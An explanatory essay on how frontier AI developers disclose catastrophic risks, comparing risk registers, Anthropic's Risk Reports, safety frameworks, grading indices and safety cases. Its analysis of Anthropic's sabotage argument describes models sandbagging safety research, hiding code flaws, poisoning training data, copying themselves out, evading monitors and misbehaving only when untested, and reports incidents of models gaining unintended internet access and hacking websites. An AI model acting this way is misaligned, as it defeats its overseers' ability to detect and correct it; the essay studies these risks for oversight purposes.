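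Chinese developers disclose some information about their risks. The Future of Life Institute found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers, and said Alibaba Cloud was unusually good at disclosing how often its models show signs of misalignment. But neither company has published a single document explaining which catastrophic risks it watches for and what it would do if a model crossed a risk threshold.

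### Is any of this a risk register?

Anthropic's Risk Report and Roadmap together are the closest thing to a published risk register. The report describes threat models, the safeguards against each and a rating of the remaining risk, which cover about half the fields in an ordinary register entry. The Roadmap adds some next actions. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on whether changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

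The biggest gap in the published documents is who is responsible for each risk. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with its whole policy, but that is different from naming the person who must explain why a particular rating got worse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes a little closer, with a chapter on how the company allocates responsibility for managing risk. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. The documents also leave out costs and don't rate every risk on a common scale.

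Fuller registers probably exist inside these companies. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for an Executive Risk Council that would follow ISO 27001, the international information security standard, which requires organisations to identify an owner for each security risk. If Anthropic carried out the plan, it should have an entry like SEC-014, the invented weight-theft example. There are good reasons not to publish that entry, but it is harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing which executive is responsible for, say, preventing misaligned behaviour.

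### Who explains a decision to go ahead?

In March 2026 Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer matched Anthropic in giving structured reasons for its decisions to proceed after assessing risks. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to cover both marginal risk, which is the risk the company adds to what others already pose, and overall risk. In principle, Anthropic could report that the industry's total risk was unacceptable and still explain why it was continuing.

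OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. In August it paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained why the company had judged a forthcoming model, Astra, to be its first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI was still writing the framework for this. By 18 November, OpenAI had a working procedure, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that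 requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it is released to the public.

So GovAI's claim is partly out of date. OpenAI now has a structured way of making these decisions and has publicly explained some of them. It does not seem to have an equivalent of Anthropic's periodic report, which covers Anthropic's models together and includes a judgment of the remaining risk, though OpenAI's reports on individual models are a partial substitute. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reported that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

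The two companies' headline risk labels also measure different things. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what Astra could do, much like the impact part of an inherent risk, while Anthropic's "low" describes the danger left after safeguards. One model could receive both labels, so they don't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had been sceptical of the new reports. He changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, because the August edition revealed alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose, provided that the company was not silently leaving out the worst of them. The same caveat applies to everything in the table.

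### The OECD's reporting scheme

Each developer designs its own framework, which makes comparison tedious. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, avoids this problem with a voluntary scheme in which it asks every participant the same questions and publishes the answers. The scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began in 2023. In September 2025, the OECD also released a comparison of how participating companies manage risk.

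Companies' answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* mostly concern methods. OpenAI's entry describes how the company hires outside "red teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. More than 100 of them, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o before its launch. This is useful for checking whether OpenAI uses outside testers, but much less useful for judging how dangerous its current models are, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the number of testers doesn't show what they found. A common questionnaire could become more useful if the new version included the rating of each risk and the date of the last review.

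### How the Future of Life Institute graded the companies

The institute's Summer 2026 index, its fourth, is the broadest attempt to compare the companies. It uses American letter grades, and three of its six categories relate most directly to risk disclosure.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
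| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, drawing on public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own scores, supplied the indicators for safety frameworks. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the categories they knew best. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

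The graders could rarely check companies' claims. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices private. As a result, companies that disclose little probably score somewhat lower than they deserve. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed. I would treat the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as a tie, and the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not mean much more.

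 The letter grades exaggerate small differences too: xAI's 0.65 is an F, while 0.70 would have been a D-.

The institute also campaigns, and some indicators reflect its own positions. Three of the ten information-sharing indicators can give companies credit for answering the institute's survey, for their stance on AI safety laws, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement. The institute organised that statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could publish excellent risk reports and still lose marks for information sharing because it disagrees with the institute about policy.

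The overall grade also covers areas other than disclosure, including military work and safety research, which is why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, finished above xAI, which has one. Despite these objections, the gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is large enough to indicate a real difference in what they publish. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it does not cover Anthropic's August report or OpenAI's disclosures about Astra.

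### Which risks the documents cover

METR found that most frameworks cover three threats: a model helping someone make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks, and doing AI research at the level of a human expert, which would speed up AI development. Fewer companies cover models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers.

Companies change which risks they list, and don't always explain why. Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons and all references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no reason in the policy, and guessed that the company thought these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. Six months later, OpenAI was treating cyberattacks as Astra's most dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) still devotes much of its September threat intelligence report to criminals and spies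 who used Claude, and argues that AI helps attackers at every stage of an intrusion, not just in finding flaws. But cyberattacks by users are not among the risks its policy singles out for a rating.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three risk areas, which don't include manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European rules. This one does include harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for AI developers names the same four risks, so the law is the most likely reason OpenAI included manipulation.

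The frameworks mostly omit harm to users, job losses and concentration of power. None of the twelve that METR compared lists job losses or concentration of power as a threat model. Cohere and NVIDIA are exceptions on harm to users, since both include discrimination and Cohere also includes child sexual abuse material. The omission is deliberate. Anthropic explained in its February report that it was concentrating on a few especially salient catastrophic risks, which is reasonable for a document of about a hundred pages.

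Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves before their suicides. These deaths fall below the threshold in most definitions of catastrophe, but they are among the few AI harms with a record of past cases, which weakens the case for leaving harm to users out of risk disclosures. Developers' most careful published risk assessments cover events that have never happened. They publish much less about harms they could start to count.

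Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, covers some of the wider issues, with headings that include democracy, prosperity and whether everyone shares in the benefits of AI. It measures progress towards the company's charter, so it is closer to an annual review than a risk assessment.

Concentration of power is the risk that fits the existing documents least well. Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering it, with a category for models that could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, but the category's only effect is to trigger an outside review if the company heavily redacts a report. The ISO definition of risk, which is based on an organization's objectives, doesn't help much either, since a developer that became extremely powerful might well have met its own objectives. To include this risk in a register, a company would have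 to list its own success as the cause of the harm.

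## How is a company-wide risk report put together?

Anthropic published two company-wide Risk Reports, in February and August 2026. No other developer seems to have published a comparable report by early December. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the rules for writing the reports. The company can revise the policy, and it had changed several of these rules by the August report.

### The practice run

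The format began with the pilot report of October 2025, which Bowman and colleagues wrote to prepare for requirements the policy might later impose. It covered only misalignment and focused on one model, Claude Opus 4. Most of its evidence stopped at 20 August, when the team sent a draft to reviewers, nearly ten weeks before the report came out on 28 October.

Anthropic (2025) said it redacted passages from the full text if publishing them would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic asked an internal Stress-Testing Team and METR to read the redacted text and judge whether the redactions were appropriate, and it published their reviews with the report.

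Anthropic next published a report on Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. The policy then in force required a written argument about misalignment once a model passed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not passed it, but admitted that this possibility was getting harder to rule out and that the judgment relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write such reports for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The first company-wide report followed two weeks later, and its section on sabotage reused the argument from the Opus 4.6 report. In April, between the two company-wide reports, Anthropic published another single-model report, on Claude Mythos Preview.

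### What the policy requires

A Risk Report describes the company's models and safeguards on a "coverage date", which can be no more than 30 days before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a report on 14 August that covered the period to 15 July, the earliest date allowed. The report therefore did not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after 15 July.

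Under the current version of the policy, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly available model, as well as any model that only staff use if Anthropic decides that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model doing large-scale research with no human involvement.

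AI can change a lot in six months, so the policy also requires separate updates on individual models. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish after it determines that the risks are significantly higher. Employees may already be using the model by then, so a slow assessment would delay the disclosure.

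The report has to explain how Anthropic chose its threat models, what its AI models can do, how they behave, and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic must then assess the remaining risk for each threat model and overall, explain whether the benefits of its work justify that risk, and outline its plans for monitoring and reducing the risk.

If Anthropic describes a safeguard in one report, it must also either keep its practice in line with the description or disclose the change, usually in the next report. It must review any decision to start using a high-risk internal model between reports, and admit when it missed a goal on its Roadmap. These rules probably produce the most useful disclosures, because they make the company compare what it wrote with what it did. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had handled 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon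 filters were off, and it corrected a verdict from February. Mowshowitz's commentary on thezvi lists other admissions, including that a group of AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

At Anthropic, staff experts write the draft and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. After they approve it, the report normally goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. So in most cases, the people who approve the assessment also decide whether to continue the work it assesses.

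Anthropic may redact text to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, the public or someone's privacy, and the policy allows other reasons. It must mark each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few redactions. This acts as a check, since an employee who has read the full version can object if the public one is misleading. The policy provides anonymous channels for reporting breaches, and bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

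### When outsiders must review it

Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the missing text would prevent an outside safety researcher from judging its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that a report meets this test.

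"Highly capable" means that a model has passed the threshold for automated AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

"Double" is more demanding than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

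$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

The gain would therefore be 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on computing power.

Anthropic concluded in August that its models had not reached the threshold. One of its tests measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2, the unreleased model, scored 62.8%, below the 85% that Anthropic associates with replacing its researchers. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so 62.8% is a high score.

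The mandatory review requirement has therefore not applied yet. Since April the trust has been able to request a review of any report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. The rule did not require METR's reviews of single sections, although the policy does describe regular outside review as an aim.

If the rule did apply, the reviewers would collectively see every section of the report, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights required them. The reviewers could have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust would have to approve the choice of reviewers. They could publish criticism as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic would send them the report within a week of giving it to the board and ask for comments within 30 days. The chief executive would already have approved the report by then, so the review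 could embarrass the company but could not inform that decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete reviews before the board sees the report.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The February report uses both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic adds to what others already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

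An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that four developers offer similar models, and that a would-be attacker tries all four. Each developer's safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of getting help is

$$1-0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

The absolute risk is 34%. Without Anthropic there would be three developers and the risk would be about 27%, so Anthropic's marginal risk is about 7 percentage points.

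Now suppose the other three developers become careless, and their safeguards fail half the time. The attacker's chance of success is 87.5% without Anthropic and 88.75% with it. Anthropic's marginal risk has dropped to just over 1 percentage point, though its own safeguards have not changed. The absolute risk is still 34%, because it is calculated as if every developer behaved like Anthropic.

A company that looked only at marginal risk could therefore justify almost any risk by pointing to worse rivals. The policy limits this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and explain what Anthropic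 has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

The definitions are somewhat inconsistent. In its section on assessing each threat, Anthropic's policy describes absolute risk as the risk left after the company's own safeguards, which risk managers would call residual risk. The February report instead defines it in terms of a hypothetical industry. The report's summary table gives one rating per threat and doesn't specify which measure it uses.

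The February report did not need the extra analysis, because Anthropic rated every threat as low or very low. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", mainly because staying in business at the frontier lets it do beneficial things, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. The sabotage section is 45 pages long, while the overall risk assessment and the weighing of benefits against risks share less than one page. Before that page, Anthropic gives a few pages of examples of the benefits, but a reader who doubts that the world needs Anthropic at the frontier will find little that addresses that doubt.

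### The February summary as a risk register

The February report summarises its findings in a table that covers four threat models. This is a condensed version:

| Threat model | Main models | Capabilities | Safeguards | Next steps | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Opus 4.6 | Staff use it heavily; no sign of dangerous, coherent goals | Monitoring, security controls, alignment audits | Improve tests and safeguards over time | Very low but not negligible |
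| Automated research | Opus 4.6 | Good at long software tasks; far from fully automating research | Monitoring of research ability; checks for dangerous goals | Develop new tests as the old ones become too easy | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Opus 4.6 and the weaker Sonnet 4 | Extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry | Filters, outside testing, vetting of exempt users, protection of weights; fewer for Sonnet 4 | Watch for new ways around the filters; change how exemptions work | Very low but not negligible |
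| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Opus 4.6 | Not yet able to help expert teams | Monitoring of capabilities | Possibly extend the filters | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The safeguards column lists both filters, which reduce the risk by making it harder to get help with a weapon, and monitoring of the model's capabilities, which only tells Anthropic when it needs to act. For novel weapons the table lists only monitoring, so the rating depends almost entirely on Opus 4.6 not being capable enough to help, and the inherent and residual risks are about the same. For known types of weapon, the model is much more capable and the low rating depends on the filters working, so the two rows could have received the same rating for different reasons.

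The next table compares the sabotage row with SEC-014, the invented register entry about stolen model weights.

| Field in SEC-014 | Equivalent for sabotage in the February report |
|---|---|
| ID and category | A heading, but no identifier |
| Scenario | A general description, which the main text divides into eight pathways |
| Inherent risk | No rating, though the main text discusses capabilities before safeguards |
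| Response and cost | Mitigation, with no cost |
| Safeguards | Yes, in general terms |
| Residual risk | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Target | None; the closest thing is a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Owner | None |
| Next action | A hope of improvement, with no date |
| Status and next review | No status; the next report is due in three to six months |

The scenario is the strongest part. Anthropic describes eight ways that sabotage could happen and assesses each one, whereas most registers would give the scenario a sentence. The target is more awkward because it is a recommendation for all developers, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee. The policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

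No row in the summary has an owner or a numerical likelihood. The main text gives a rough figure for impact, since Anthropic prioritizes kinds of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half. This is a proportional increase, so it would raise a 2% chance to at least 3%, or a 10% chance to at least 15%. The threat-model section does not give the starting chance, so readers can't calculate the absolute increase in risk.

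The next steps have no deadlines. "We hope to improve assessments and mitigations over time" could be repeated in every future edition without being false. The Roadmap has more specific goals, but readers have to work out which goal is meant to reduce which risk.

The summary also has no escalation trigger, meaning a measurement that would force someone to reconsider the rating. The main text comes close to one. Anthropic writes there that major sabotage would be very unlikely if people closely checked everything a model produces, and highly plausible if models did important technical work with very little oversight. A company could measure where it stands between these extremes, for example by tracking the share of important code that a person reviews, and promise to reassess the risk if that share fell below a set level. The policy does have triggers based on what the models can do.

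Some of these omissions are also common in published risk registers. The Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Corporate Risk Register (July 2026)* (2026), from Ireland's public auditor, opens with a chart that sorts the office's own risks by likelihood and impact after safeguards. Like Anthropic, the office describes likelihood in words, from "remote" to "already happening", but its words form an ordered scale. The chart also shows how many risks moved since the previous quarter. Three risks were "more likely than not" and would cause "very significant damage", one more than in the spring. A reader would need to compare two of Anthropic's reports to learn something similar.

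### Following one argument to its conclusion

The August report is 186 pages long, and more than sixty of those pages are in the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, previously called the sabotage section. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable Model 2. The section covers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later.

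The eight pathways are the same as in February. A model could deliberately do poor work on safety research or actively undermine it. It could hide flaws in code or corrupt training data to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers, or run inside the company without permission. It could interfere with research at another AI developer or with government decisions.

Anthropic narrowed the scope in one respect. In February it counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause, but the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, so the two ratings don't cover the same causes. Mowshowitz objects to the exclusion, arguing that much of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the model was trying to do.

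August's definition of misalignment is unusual because it applies to a computation inside a model, not to the model as a whole. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Internal scheming would count even if the model then produced a harmless answer.

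Anthropic then divides the total expected harm into parts and makes eight numbered claims about them. Written as a sum, the argument is:

$$R = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{pervasive}} + R_{\text{context}} + R_{\text{other}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The first term is the risk from misalignment that Anthropic already has reason to believe exists. The second and third are risks from severe misalignment that it hasn't discovered, which could be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in some. The fourth term covers any route to catastrophe outside the eight pathways, and the fifth covers misalignment that someone created on purpose.

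Each of the first three terms is a product:

$$R_i = P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here $P$ is the chance that the misalignment exists, $H$ is the harm we would expect it to cause if nothing stopped it, and $U$ is the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. In its claims, Anthropic describes the rough sizes of these terms in words.

| Type of misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Share that safeguards miss |
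|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the important possibilities, which makes the fourth term small. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

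Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to check and control them. Most of the argument depends on this claim, although it does not appear in the sum, and Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if it were false. The February argument left this question until its third and fourth claims. Moving it to the front makes sense because Anthropic relies heavily on not having seen certain kinds of bad behaviour, which is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden it.

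The effect could be large because one mistake would change several terms at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment and that safeguards would miss half the harm. The risk is then 0.5% of $H$. If the models turned out to be good at hiding, the chance might rise to 10% and the safeguards might miss everything, making the risk 10% of $H$, twenty times as much. The insider in the SEC-014 example caused the same kind of problem by defeating two safeguards together.

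Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly on tests of the skills they would need. They are poor at complicated reasoning that they don't write down, at keeping relevant facts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing the right moments to misbehave. Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert abilities might hide them during the tests, but still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

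Claim 2 concerns the misbehaviour that Anthropic has already seen. Anthropic thinks the models were mostly trying to complete their tasks and were not pursuing catastrophic aims. However, deliberately poor work is hard to detect, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, has four supports:

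- Earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to have it, and the company trained the new ones in similar ways.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was not subtle.
- The training methods for the new models were somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment did not find it.

Anthropic says each support alone makes the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only to the extent that one could fail without the others. The first and last both assume that Anthropic would have noticed pervasive misalignment, so they depend on Claim 1. Anthropic has also been less confident in the second since the Hugging Face breach.

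Claim 4 is a similar argument about context-dependent misalignment, held with less confidence because a problem that appears rarely is easier to miss. Tests might be unable to reproduce the context, for example if a model behaves badly only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from known and context-dependent misalignment. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, the argument has four steps: a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then fix the problem. Repetition helps a great deal here. If there were only a 10% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one in thirty would be

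$$1-0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

But this assumes that each attempt is equally likely to be caught. The calculation fails if a model can recognise when it is less likely to be caught, so the argument again depends on Claim 1. There is also evidence that Anthropic can overlook repeated problems. Mowshowitz notes that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by the events at OpenAI.

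Under the more cautious Claim 6, safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to limit harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Even that may be too optimistic, because if a problem were present across most of a model's work and nobody had noticed it, the monitoring would already have failed.

Claim 7 is hard to prove because nobody can list the dangers they haven't thought of. Handling eight known pathways well is reassuring about unknown ones only if the eight are representative, and they may not be, because Anthropic designed its safeguards with them in mind. The case for Claim 8 is that deliberately introduced misalignment would be hard to hide from Anthropic's checks, and that few people capable of hiding it would want a catastrophe. But someone could tamper with a model for a modest purpose, such as favouring a company, and accidentally cause much worse effects.

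The section also lists four limitations, three of which bear directly on whether Anthropic would notice a problem. The models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

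Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and published the review. Claude raised the possibility that training had affected the behaviour that the alignment assessment measures, which would make a good result less informative. It is odd for a Claude model to review an argument about whether Claude models can be trusted, but the review points readers to a weakness they might otherwise miss.

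Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", the rating from February, but chose the higher one because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. A lower rating would also have been hard to reconcile with Claim 8, which rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, because the overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

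## How do risk reports differ from safety frameworks and safety cases?

Anthropic's August argument about misalignment has numbered claims, evidence and an overall conclusion, so it looks a lot like a safety case. The biggest difference is that Anthropic can continue even if the argument fails, by rating the risk as high and explaining why it is going ahead. An oil company, by contrast, can't run a platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

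### One risk in four documents

Suppose a company worries that someone with ordinary scientific training will use its model to make a biological weapon. Its private register might have an entry (invented here) about a user with a biology degree who gets past the model's filters and follows its advice to make and release a pathogen. The entry lists an inherent risk of 2% a year, a residual risk of 0.1%, and a 1 September deadline for the head of safeguards to find a faster way of fixing jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards).

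A safety framework describes a level of ability rather than a probability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic promises that its protections against this threat will be at least as strong as its existing ones, which include filters, vetting of users exempt from the filters, and rewards for reporting jailbreaks.

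A risk report gives a judgement of the remaining danger, such as February's "very low but not negligible" for known types of weapon. A safety case would have to show that the risk from one model in one setting was below a limit set in advance.

| Document | What the company commits to | Who has to prove what | What would show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Finishing the next action and telling managers about changes | The owner justifies the rating to colleagues | The residual risk turns out to be 1%, or the deadline passes |
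| Framework threshold | Stronger safeguards once a model reaches the threshold | Depends on the wording: testers may have to show that the model is dangerous, or that it isn't | A model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready |
| Risk report | Describing the risk candidly and disclosing changes to safeguards | The company gives its reasons, but a bad rating doesn't block anything | A safeguard was off when the report described it as on, or the reasons don't support the rating |
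| Safety case | Not going ahead until the argument holds | The company has to show that the system is safe enough | An essential claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt |

A rating in words, such as "very low", is very hard to refute. If the true chance of an attack were 10% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of a year without one, and after such a year the company's rating would seem correct. Readers are more likely to catch a factual mistake, such as the unfiltered contractor traffic that Anthropic disclosed in August.

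Thresholds are easier to check but sensitive to wording. In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires only damage comparable to COVID-19. The threshold now also depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred top specialists. The first change makes the threshold easier to reach, and the second could make it easier or harder.

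The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it is with biological weapons. According to Anthropic, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

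From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In May 2025, the company decided it could no longer make a good enough case about biological weapons and turned on stronger protections, although nobody had shown that the model had reached the threshold. If the policy had instead required proof that the model was dangerous, the company would not have had to add those protections.

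### Where safety cases come from

British nuclear operators have written safety cases for decades. They need one for each stage of a site's life, from design to dismantling, and the regulator expects a full review about every ten years.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules, and one had visited Piper Alpha the month before without spotting its main weaknesses. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that operators should have to identify the major hazards on their own platforms and demonstrate that they had controlled them. Regulations followed in 1992. Operators know their platforms better than any inspector, so it makes sense for them to do the analysis, but the regulator decides whether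 it is good enough.

Britain's railways had a weaker version of this arrangement. When the government privatised them in the 1990s, it required train companies to write safety cases, but Railtrack, which owned the tracks and earned its income from the train companies, judged the cases. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, the government gave the job of judging them to the safety regulator. In 2006 it replaced railway safety cases with a system of certificates.

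### How the argument fits together

Many safety engineers lay out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as test results or maintenance records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and people leave it out most often. For example, a passed test supports a safety claim only if the test resembles real use.

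Here is a small safety case for the biological weapons risk, with invented numbers. The top claim is that releasing the model with its safeguards on adds at most 0.2 percentage points a year to the chance of a biological attack by someone with ordinary scientific training. Three smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people a year would seriously try | Police records and estimates from security officials | Past attempts are a fair guide to future ones |
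| Unrestricted help from the model would raise each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points | A laboratory trial of novices with and without the model | The tasks in the trial resemble the hardest steps of a real attempt |
| Safeguards stop 95% of these people from getting that help | Only 5% of hired testers got past the filters | The testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers |

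The added risk is roughly the product of the three numbers:

$$20 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

That is 0.1% a year, half the limit. A reviewer's job is now to attack the claims one by one. The 95% figure assumes that each attacker has to find a way past the filters alone, but people share jailbreaks online. If a working jailbreak were public for one month of the year, everyone who tried in that month would get help, and the risk would be

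$$20 \times 0.001 \times \left(\tfrac{11}{12} \times 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{12} \times 1\right) \approx 0.0026$$

This is 0.26%, which is above the limit, so the case fails. Engineers call an objection like this a defeater. To repair the case, the company needs a fourth claim about how quickly it finds and fixes public jailbreaks. If $s$ is the share of the year in which one is available, the risk stays within the limit when

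$$0.05(1-s) + s \le 0.10$$

which gives an $s$ of about 5%, or 19 days a year. The company could put that number in its register as the point at which someone must reconsider the rating.

The first two rows of the example are the weakest. Hardly anyone has tried to cause a biological catastrophe, so an estimate of 20 attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The structure lets the reader see which guess the conclusion depends on, but it doesn't make that guess more accurate.

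### Can safety cases work for AI?

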